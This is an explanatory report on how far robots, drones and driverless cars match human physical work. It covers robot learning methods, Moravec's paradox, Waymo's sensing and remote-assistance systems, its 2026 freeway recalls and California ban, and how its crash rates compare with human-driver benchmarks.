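# Will AI soon outperform humans at physical work? The evidence from driverless cars, drones and multimodal models

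## What it means for a machine to outperform people at physical work

Physical work is work that changes the material world, such as carrying things, assembling them or driving. Robots have done some of it since the early 1960s, and the number of industrial robots in use reached five million in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). Most of them repeat movements that an engineer programmed for one spot on one production line. The claim that AI will soon outperform people at physical work is about machines that can cope with a much broader range of settings, including streets, warehouses and kitchens that nobody has arranged for them. People who make this claim usually point to driverless taxis, drones and multimodal frontier models, which are the leading general-purpose AI models that take in images or video as well as text. Engineers have begun to connect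 such models to robot bodies.

The claim that machines outperform people at physical work can mean that they do a particular task better, that they deliver the same result for less money, or that they have taken on a large share of the work people now do. Machines often meet one of these standards without meeting the others. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) judged that Stretch, a mobile arm from Boston Dynamics, appears to unload heavy boxes from containers faster than people. Stretch costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, so whether it saves money depends on how many hours a year a warehouse can keep it busy. Machines can also be widely used without being good at much, as at Amazon, which has deployed more than a million robotic units, most of them with little autonomy.

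### Scripted, teleoperated and autonomous machines

A count of robots means little unless we know what controls them. A scripted robot repeats a fixed routine, such as welding the same joint on a car frame thousands of times, and is very reliable because the factory keeps its surroundings the same. A teleoperated robot is controlled by a person at a distance. An autonomous robot perceives its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without human control, and only this kind is direct evidence of what AI can do.

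Definitions of "robot" differ on whether the word covers teleoperated machines. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standard, requires a robot to have a degree of autonomy, so it classifies a teleoperated arm as a "robotic device". *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) counts teleoperated surgical instruments as robots, but ones without AI. The distinction between autonomous and teleoperated machines matters most with videos, because a humanoid watering a plant looks much the same whether software or a person in the next room moves its arms. Rivière and Denain concluded that one such demonstration, by the company 1X, was probably not autonomous.

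Many working machines combine autonomy with teleoperation. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices, and acknowledges that many unusual situations needed teleoperation. Remote assistance is a lighter form of help, in which remote staff advise the machine but it still controls its own movement.

### What "better" can measure

Rivière and Denain judged each task by reliability, speed, cost and transfer. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed without human help. Transfer means performing well on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Safety is a further criterion for vehicles and drones. It is meaningful only when compared with a human benchmark, the rate at which people crash or err in comparable conditions. Arguments over the crash record of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, are largely about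 that benchmark.

A machine can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, as four cases from Rivière and Denain show.

| Machine and task | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| DYNA-1, folding napkins | 24 hours without human help, 99.4% success | About 60% of human speed |
| Stretch, unloading boxes | Appears faster than a person | An employee must bring it to the right place |
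| Amazon's Vulcan, picking and stowing goods | Near human speed on each operation, no breaks | Works in a zone without people and can barely move about |
| Figure's humanoid, sorting packages | Over 95% success in an uncut hour | About four times slower than a worker |

Robots can make up for some slowness by working longer hours. DYNA-1's 24 hours at 60% of human speed equal more than 14 hours of human folding, or nearly two shifts. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, and argue that a 20-hour working day compensates. That holds only at the fast end of that range, because 20 hours at a third of human speed equals a little under seven hours of human work, and at a tenth of human speed it equals two.

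A small difference in success rate can mean a large difference in the number of failures. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time fails 50 times in a thousand attempts, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails once. Errors also accumulate over a long job. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time, and one failure spoils the result, the whole job succeeds only about 60% of the time.

Demonstrations most often leave out how well a robot's skills transfer to unfamiliar settings. The company Physical Intelligence filmed a robot unlocking a door with a key, which takes great precision. But the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, and Rivière and Denain inferred that the company had trained it on those same locks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives robots a success rate of 89.4% on a benchmark of simulated handling tasks and 12% on real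 household tasks. The two figures cover different tasks, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much worse robots do in unfamiliar settings.

### Absolute and comparative advantage

Even if a machine beat people on every measure, that would not settle which tasks each should do. A worker has an absolute advantage in a task when they do it better than another worker, or need fewer resources for the same result. Comparative advantage depends on opportunity cost, the value of what the worker could otherwise have done with the time. The worker with the lower opportunity cost for a task has the comparative advantage in it, even if they are worse at every task. David Ricardo formalised the distinction in 1817. An essay on the economics site Econlib gives the example of a master weaver of the 1800s who could do everything better than an apprentice but left the bobbins to the apprentice,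 because winding yarn would have taken time away from the loom.

Take a warehouse with one robot and one worker, and these invented figures:

| | Boxes unloaded per hour | Shirts folded per hour | Boxes given up per shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 600 | 60 | 10 |
| Worker | 200 | 40 | 5 |

The robot has the absolute advantage in both tasks. The worker gives up fewer boxes for each shirt folded and so has the comparative advantage in folding. Suppose 320 shirts need folding in an eight-hour day. If the worker folds them, it takes the whole day, and the robot unloads 4,800 boxes. If the robot folds them, it takes five hours and twenty minutes, and the robot unloads 1,600 boxes in the time left while the worker unloads another 1,600 over the day. The total is then 3,200 boxes, a third fewer than when the worker folds, even though the robot folds faster.

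The example works because robot hours are scarce. If the warehouse can rent a second robot, an hour of the worker's folding is worth no more than the 40 minutes of robot time that would produce the same 40 shirts. That is $20 when a robot hour costs $30, and $4 when it costs $6. A fall in the robot's price may therefore lower the worker's wage, even though the worker keeps a comparative advantage in folding.

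Noahpinion's blog post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that people could keep well-paid work even if AI did everything better, provided some limit, such as scarce computing power, applies to AI and not to people. The post also gives a counterexample. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived, because stables took up urban land and horses needed human care, and owners could use both more profitably elsewhere. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) points out a limit that does apply to robots, which is that they are physical objects and can't be copied the way software can. But robots also need energy and space, as people do, and competition for shared resources is what caused the decline in horses.

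### How robots learn a task

The learned part of a robot's control system is its policy, the function that turns what the machine senses into its next action. The inputs are typically camera images, joint positions and sometimes a written instruction. The output is often a short series of movements. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small experiment that applies the main ways of training a policy to one task. A cheap 3D-printed arm had to pick up a chess king and move it between two named squares, such as e4 and a5.

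Imitation learning trains a policy on demonstrations. One of the researchers steered the arm through 261 moves with a second, matching arm while a computer recorded the camera images and joint positions. In the simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, a program then adjusts the policy until its predicted actions match the recorded ones. In one common version it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\right]$$

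where $D$ is the set of recordings, $o$ is what the robot sensed at a given moment, $a$ is what the demonstrator did, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to that action. The method is simple and effective, but it has a weakness that the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls covariate shift: the situations a robot meets in use differ from those in its training data. The robot's own mistakes help to cause this. As *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains, an early error can bring the robot into a position that the demonstrator rarely visited, where a further error is more likely.

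Fine-tuning means further training a broadly trained model on a small set of examples for one job. Kripner and Straka began with π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. Such a model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements.

Training in simulation replaces the real robot with a software copy, which can practise without breaking anything or needing a person to reset the board. The two researchers built a copy of the arm and the board and used a scripted program to generate 10,000 successful demonstrations in simulation. A policy trained on these and then fine-tuned on 128 real demonstrations succeeded in 18 of 25 trials on the real arm, compared with 2 of 25 for a policy without the simulated training. With 32 real demonstrations, the figures were 7 and 0.

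In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions, receives a score, and shifts towards actions that raise it. Because the machine does not copy anyone, it can in principle surpass its teachers. But the training may not help. Kripner and Straka added a reinforcement-learning stage in simulation in four runs, and success did not improve in any of them.

Their recordings also allow a comparison between the policy and the person. Under human control, the arm completed 259 of its 261 moves. The best policy completed 18 of 25 on the same arm, at a third of the pace, even though the king was centred on its square for the policy and up to 8 millimetres off centre for the human operator. The motors and gripper were evidently good enough, and the policy fell short in controlling them.

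### Moravec's paradox

Software has been able to choose strong chess moves for decades, but physically moving the pieces is harder for a machine. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, wrote in 1988 that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. Skills that people find effortless are hard to program. In 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI listed some that robots still could not do, including hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it.

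Moravec's own explanation was that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving in animals, while abstract reasoning is recent and not intrinsically difficult. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) argues that evolution cannot have stored the skills themselves, because the human genome holds roughly 400 megabytes and the brain's connections something like 100 terabytes. It must instead have tuned the brain's layout and way of learning, along with the eyes and limbs that serve it, and tuned them hardest for abilities that are both old and vital to survival. Erdil adds that these abilities look easy because people judge difficulty by how much individuals differ, and nearly everyone walks and grasps about equally well. Erdil calls this account speculative, and it assumes that evolution was still finding improvements late in the process.

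Another explanation is scarce training data. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data for a large vision-language model. The largest reported set of teleoperated robot data covers about one year. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) notes that pooling data is also awkward because each robot body senses and acts in its own way, whereas language models all learn from the same languages.

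How soon robots could outperform people depends partly on which explanation is right. If evolution's head start is the obstacle, engineers need better learning algorithms, and nobody can schedule those. But if the obstacle is a lack of data, companies can collect it, and some have. The robotics company Generalist reported in April 2026 that it had gathered half a million hours of data, about 57 years, from devices worn by people doing everyday activities. After training on this data and about an hour of robot data per task, its GEN-1 model averaged 99% success on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones. Models without the broad training averaged 19%. These are the company's own results on simple, repetitive tasks, but they are evidence against the idea that a capable robot needs 100,000 years of robot recordings.

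*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) combines both explanations with two others, tacit knowledge (know-how that people cannot put into words) and the gap in efficiency between brains and current algorithms. Schaal had AI models score 19,000 job tasks on all four. Maintenance, agriculture and construction ranked as least exposed to automation, and management and science as most exposed. The ranking shows what the explanations imply but cannot confirm them, because it assumes they are true.

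Arguably, the paradox explains nothing. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that no one has ever tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Tic-tac-toe is easy for both people and computers, and predicting share prices is hard for both, but researchers find neither worth discussing. Leaving such tasks out creates, almost by construction, an inverse relationship between what is hard for people and what is hard for computers. The essay's best evidence is computer vision, once a standard example of the paradox, which improved abruptly around 2012 when researchers began to run neural networks on graphics chips. This shows that decades of slow progress are poor grounds for expecting decades more, though it does not show that physical skills are easy.

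Some physical skills are also harder for robots than others. Goldberg observes that simulation works well for robots that fly or walk and badly for robots that handle objects, because contact depends on friction and tiny deformations that software reproduces poorly. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass, while Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off and still arrive. Cars and drones spend most of their time avoiding contact, which helps explain why they reached paying customers while most household robots were still in the laboratory.

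## How a driverless car works and where it fails

A driverless car avoids the problems of contact that robot hands face, but it has very little time to react. Suppose a car is travelling along a city street at 25 miles per hour when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead. The car responds in five stages, which engineers call sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, and its software repeats them many times a second.

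Sensing collects raw measurements. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of microphones, with overlapping views of up to 500 metres (Waymo, 2024). A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Light takes about 133 billionths of a second to reach the pedestrian and come back, and the computer works out the distance from that delay. Radar does the same with radio waves, and also measures an object's speed from the change in their frequency.

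Perception turns the measurements into a description of the street, such as a stationary van and a person at its front corner moving towards the lane at walking pace. Prediction then estimates where everything will be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. The pedestrian, for example, may stop at the edge of the van or keep walking. Prediction can also allow for people no sensor has detected, so a cautious system slows down near a parked van because someone may be on the strip of pavement behind it.

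During planning, the software scores possible movements, such as braking hard or braking while steering left, for collision risk, legality and comfort. Steering left scores badly if a cyclist is on that side. During control, the software turns the chosen movement into brake pressure and steering angle, then corrects the car's course if it strays from the intended path.

The distance the car needs to stop is

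$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ is the delay before the brakes act and $a$ is the rate of braking. Assume braking of 7 metres per second squared. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 26 metres, and would hit the pedestrian at roughly 20 miles per hour. A computer that takes 0.3 seconds needs about 12 metres and stops well short. The two delays are only illustrative, but they show why an emergency like this one favours a machine. Quick reactions are no help when the software has misunderstood the scene or chosen the wrong response to it, and those are the faults behind Waymo's recalls of 2026.

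### Level 4 and the operating domain

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and brakes while a person supervises. At Level 3, the system drives but may require the person in the driver's seat to take over. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within a stated operating domain, and if something goes wrong, it must bring the car to a safe state without relying on a person to take over. A Level 5 system would do the same wherever a competent person could drive. Waymo's taxis are Level 4.

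The operating domain is the set of places, roads, weather and other conditions in which the engineers designed the system to work. Regulators also help determine it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger domain for Waymo in November 2025, and Waymo's map shows the added parts of Northern California. The California Public Utilities Commission, which had to consider passenger safety, approved the matching safety plan almost nine months later, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). New York State does not allow driverless vehicles.

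Driverless cars can get stuck at the edge of their domain even when nothing in them is broken. The Washington Times (2024) reported that seven Waymo taxis, heading back to their depot in San Francisco one evening, came to a road closure. The only way round was a freeway, which a human driver would have taken, but Waymo did not yet have permission to drive there without a person at the wheel. The cars pulled over and stopped, blocking other drivers, and a roadside team cleared them within half an hour.

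A good safety record can prove an absolute advantage over human drivers only for the conditions in the cars' domain. A person with a licence may drive in a snowstorm or a flood, usually at greater risk, and those miles count in the human record. Waymo can stop service instead, which is sensible. In May 2026 it suspended all rides in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas during extreme weather, after some of its cars had driven into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026).

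### Separate modules or one network

In a modular system, each stage of the pedestrian example is a separate piece of software that passes its result to the next. Engineers can test each piece separately, and after a mistake they can check whether perception missed the pedestrian or planning produced a bad response. The weakness is that useful information can be lost between stages. If perception passes on only "pedestrian, walking pace", planning can't take into account that the pedestrian was looking at a phone.

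An end-to-end network is a single learned model that turns sensor data into driving commands. Engineers train it largely by imitation, as with the chess-moving arm, using recordings of human driving. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, defended this design in October 2025 using the example of a large puddle. A driver can go through the puddle or use the oncoming lane to go around it, and the better choice depends on how the water looks and how far ahead the road is clear. Engineers would find it hard to write a rule for that trade-off, but a network can learn it from examples. However, when the network makes a mistake, nobody can easily find the part responsible or be sure that retraining has fixed the problem.

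In practice the two designs have moved closer together. Tesla's engineers also train their network to produce readable intermediate results, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space. In December 2025, Waymo described its system as using large neural networks that engineers can train together from end to end. The networks pass along both explicit objects, such as "cyclist" or "lane", and richer learned signals. One part responds quickly to the sensors, while a vision-language model handles scenes that need more interpretation, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Separate software checks the proposed path before the car follows it. Waymo still rejects a purely end-to-end design, according to ArenaEV's list of the lessons the company published in August 2026.

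### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

The companies disagree more sharply about sensors. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* contrasts a Waymo, which builds a detailed 3D model of the street from laser and radar reflections, with a Tesla Cybercab, which has eight cameras but no laser or radar sensors. Cameras capture colour, text and brake lights but do not measure distance, so Tesla's network has to estimate it from cues such as an object's apparent size and how its image shifts as the car moves.

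People drive by sight, without lasers, so cameras must in principle provide enough information for driving. Cameras are also cheap, and millions of Tesla owners already have them. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software must choose between them when their readings conflict.

Waymo replies that Tesla has set itself a harder problem than it needs to. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, wrote in a post that "Cameras are incredible, but they aren't enough" (quoted in The Verge's *In a swipe at Tesla, Waymo says ‘cameras… aren’t enough’*). A year earlier, he had told Fortune (2025) that lidar and radar provide "an additional safety net". The sensors tend to fail in different conditions. Darkness and glare hamper cameras but not lidar, and radar works through fog and heavy rain, though its picture is coarse.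 Waymo (2026) says that lidar and radar still provide backup when something limits the view of its newest cameras, which have 17 megapixels and their own cleaning system.

The example of the pedestrian behind the van supports Waymo's case, especially at night, because an early, certain distance measurement leaves more room to brake. But more sensors do not help the software interpret what they detect. Lidar can locate every cone on a freeway to within centimetres, and the software may still not recognise that the cones close a lane.

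### Finding and fixing rare failures

A fleet of cars on public roads produces far more data than has been available for robots that handle objects. Elluswamy has said that Tesla customers' cars can supply about 500 years of driving every day. Nearly all of it is uneventful, so engineers have to find the few useful seconds. They set the software to flag events such as hard braking, a request for remote help or a human driver's sudden correction, then search the recordings for similar scenes.

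Next, engineers rebuild the scene in simulation and vary it. The pedestrian can step out half a second later, or run, or appear at dusk in the rain. The engineers retrain the software or change its rules, then test the new version on these variations. They also run it through thousands of older scenes to check that the fix has not broken anything else. Simulation can also cover events the fleet has never recorded. A simulator that Waymo announced in February 2026 generates matching camera and lidar data for scenes such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

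Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how software updates can both spread and correct a fault across a fleet. US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo slowed to 5 miles per hour for one and then drove on before the arm had folded back. The company detected the event while monitoring its fleet, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The recall covered software from the release of 20 August until the release of 5 November, which suggests that an update had introduced the fault. Every car with that software had the same fault, and the next release could reach all of them without a trip to a garage. Human drivers learn individually, so no single lesson can improve or worsen the driving of thousands of them overnight.

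Simulation is least useful for situations that nobody has thought to include, and for those where the software's general response is wrong. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars on faster roads that could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping. The error was in the software's response, since the sensors had detected the water.

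### Remote assistance

When the software cannot settle on a safe way forward, it can ask a person. Waymo has described the procedure in outline:

1. The car sends a request, along with live video from its cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. A typical occasion is a street that may or may not be closed. If it can do so safely, the car keeps driving while it waits.
2. A remote worker studies the scene and answers a question, such as whether the road is closed, or suggests a lane or a path to take.
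3. The software checks the advice against its own sensor data. It can reject the advice, and it continues to do the steering and braking.
4. If advice does not solve the problem, Waymo can send a roadside team to move the car.

A delay in the video link is less dangerous here than in teleoperation, since the car can brake for a pedestrian on its own. But the procedure works best when the car can stop and wait without causing problems.

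It also assumes that few cars need help at once. In an invented fleet of 1,000 cars, 20 remote staff spend half a minute on each request. If each car needs help once an hour, about eight of the staff are busy at any moment and waits are short. If a power cut makes each car need help after every six minutes of driving, the staff can answer 2,400 requests an hour, which is enough to keep about 240 cars moving. The other 760 are standing still at any moment, and each car waits about 19 minutes for every six it drives.

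Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a blackout knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes the trouble to cars that could not operate without working signals. According to Waymo, its software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person. So many requests came in at once that answers were late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service. If its account is right, requesting confirmation was a reasonable precaution for each car but caused delays when many cars did it at the same time.

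### The freeway suspensions of 2026

Waymo began to offer passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Freeways have no pedestrians or junctions, but they do have roadworks, and by the following spring the cars were entering closed construction zones. According to the company's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car in Phoenix passed a ramp-closure sign and entered a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures.

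On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction lanes. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, quotes a post by a passenger who "felt utterly helpless" when their car went through cones and sped away from police. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and that week took its taxis off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

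The filing gives two causes, which correspond to different stages of the pedestrian example. Sometimes the software failed to recognise the construction zone, a perception error. It also gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, a planning error, so a car might detect the cones and still drive between them to avoid something else.

In June Waymo recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel. Between 16 and 29 June it installed software that was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it tracked planned roadworks and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a closed zone. According to the filing, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, while press reports date the gradual return of freeway rides to late July.

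After the repair, three Waymos still entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. Within days another met a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which police cars weave across the lanes to slow everyone behind them. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) describes a video in which the Waymo tried to pass the two patrol cars, then tried to go around when an officer swerved in front of it.

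Effective 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on freeways. A DMV spokesman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). The order became public on 17 November. It applied only in California, but Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with a specialist at the wheel. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that the one on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

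Later that month Waymo filed two more recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The freeway recall followed 11 entries into closed lanes, and Waymo still had no final remedy on 28 November, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026).

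None of this has to show up in a crash rate. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 270 million driverless miles, but a car that speeds through a work zone without hitting anyone adds only crash-free miles to that total. An average can also hide a high risk in one kind of driving. If freeways made up 2% of a fleet's miles and the risk there tripled, the overall crash rate would rise by only 4%, though road workers on those freeways would face the full increase.

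The incursions also came in clusters, so "largely isolated" describes them poorly: five happened on one day in April, seven on one day in May, and three on one day in November. If a human driver misreads a line of cones, the next driver may well read it correctly, but cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place. A rare situation can therefore produce several failures before anyone steps in. Still, the incursions do not prove that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers on freeways. People enter closed lanes too, and a fair comparison would need to account for how often, which crash records do not measure.

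### The people behind the scenes

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT's AgeLab, objects to the word "autonomous". He told Sataua (2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*) that the cars are highly automated but depend on "human components behind the scenes". He thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about these limits, and that passengers could then better judge when to rely on the cars.

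Waymo's statement for the same article discussed safety in general but did not address the point about staff. The company usually replies that remote workers give advice while the software drives. That is correct under the definitions of remote assistance and teleoperation, since a remote worker who confirms that a street is closed is not driving the car. But the service still depends on people, as Reimer says. The blackout showed how much the service can slow down when remote staff cannot keep up, and the June recall addressed a software fault partly by giving them a larger role.

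Those staff can do less on freeways, because at 65 miles per hour a car travels about 290 metres in the ten seconds a person might need to look at the video and reply. If the car has just passed between two cones, workers may be in the lane ahead, and the software has to make the first decision without help.

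## Whether driverless cars crash less than human drivers

On city streets, Waymo's cars crash far less often per mile than the people who drive there. The company's data show 82% fewer crashes that injure someone, and an independent study of an earlier period found 81% fewer. There is still little evidence on deaths or on other companies' cars, and Waymo has not yet published a comparison for freeways.

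### How to build a human benchmark

A crash rate depends heavily on what counts as a crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) lists three rates for human drivers in San Francisco. The rate is 5.9 crashes per million miles based on police reports, and 10.5 when an estimate of unreported crashes is added. It is 64.9 in a set of mostly ride-hailing cars, because their cameras and motion sensors also recorded minor contacts.

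Driverless car companies report even minor crashes. NHTSA has required them to report crashes since 2021, and until June 2025 the rule covered almost any contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Police records leave out many minor crashes, so comparing them directly with these reports makes driverless cars look worse than they are.

One remedy is to count only crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, which people are more likely to report. NHTSA estimates that police still don't learn of 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers, so Waymo divides the police figure for injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. It doesn't correct the figures for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those human rates are probably a little too low.

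The benchmark for human drivers must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a fleet's record counts each of its own cars that crashes. In 2022, people in the US drove 3.2 trillion miles, and police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. Per million miles, that is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles, and only the second rate is comparable with a fleet's.

Finally, the human miles have to come from similar roads. Waymo uses police records from the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most:

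$$B = \sum_i w_i \, \frac{c_i}{m_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of human-driven vehicles that crashed in area $i$, $m_i$ is the number of miles people drove there, and $w_i$ is the share of Waymo's miles in that area. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. The city's average is 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 4.8. A fleet with 3 crashes per million miles would have a higher crash rate than the city's average driver, but a lower one than people who split their driving between the two areas as the fleet does.

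### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. The table shows their rate of crashes in which anyone was hurt, whether inside or outside the Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
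| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injure or kill someone. The human benchmark is 0.21 per million miles, so people driving the same distance as Waymo's cars would have had about 57 such crashes. Waymo's cars had about three, and the city figures imply that one was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco. Luck can't explain much of this gap. A fleet that averaged almost nine such crashes over that distance could have had only three by luck, but even that average would be 85% below the human figure.

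Missing police reports are a bigger concern. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report confirming the injury, and it labels the others "unknown", so the number of serious crashes could rise. If it doubled from three to six, the reduction would still be 89%.

The improvement varies a lot with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. They had seven with pedestrians, compared with 93, and two that involved no other vehicle or person, compared with 72. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars had 88, about half the predicted 169, and these made up nearly half of their injury crashes. Even a careful driver can do little about someone behind them who fails to brake.

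### The independent study

Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, although it publishes the list of crashes so that others can check them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made its own comparison with a different method. Its paper, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), started from 1,692 federal reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The paper then excluded about a quarter of these, mostly because the incident was not on a public road, a person was driving or there was no actual crash.

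They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymos. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so it had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. That is a 68% reduction, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%.

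| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

We can conclude almost nothing from the Austin result, which is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Waymo's later figure for the city covers 38 times as many miles.

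The weak point of this method is the researchers' judgement about what a reasonable person would report. Driverless Waymos had 372 incidents in the final sample, or 7.4 per million miles. Without that judgement, Waymo would have looked almost twice as crash-prone as human drivers. Teoh and colleagues checked their decisions by looking for signs of police involvement in the reports. They found them in 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no". That is reassuring, though different readers would have arrived at a somewhat different number.

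The injury result depends less on judgement. The study found 14 injury crashes, or 0.28 per million miles, compared with 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 81%. Another seven crashes had injuries of unknown severity, or possibly none. If all seven are counted as injury crashes, the reduction is 72%.

In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended another car twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers, and were rear-ended 13 times, 40% below the human rate. The researchers judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes.

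IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for one number, the miles its cars had driven, because no federal rule requires companies to report mileage. The difference in crash rates would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its mileage threefold, which seems very unlikely. But IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as warning that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

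### Why the San Francisco figures differ

In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while IIHS found a reduction of only 35%. Much of the gap arises because the IIHS figure includes crashes that damaged only property. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS data show 0.31 per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, a 76% reduction.

The rest comes mainly from the human benchmark. Each of these figures is a rate of injury crashes for human drivers in "San Francisco":

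| Benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Whole urban area, including Oakland (IIHS) | 1.27 |
| San Francisco County, police reports only | 3.98 |
| The county, with an estimate for unreported crashes | 5.82 |
| The county, also weighted towards the streets Waymo uses | 6.71 |

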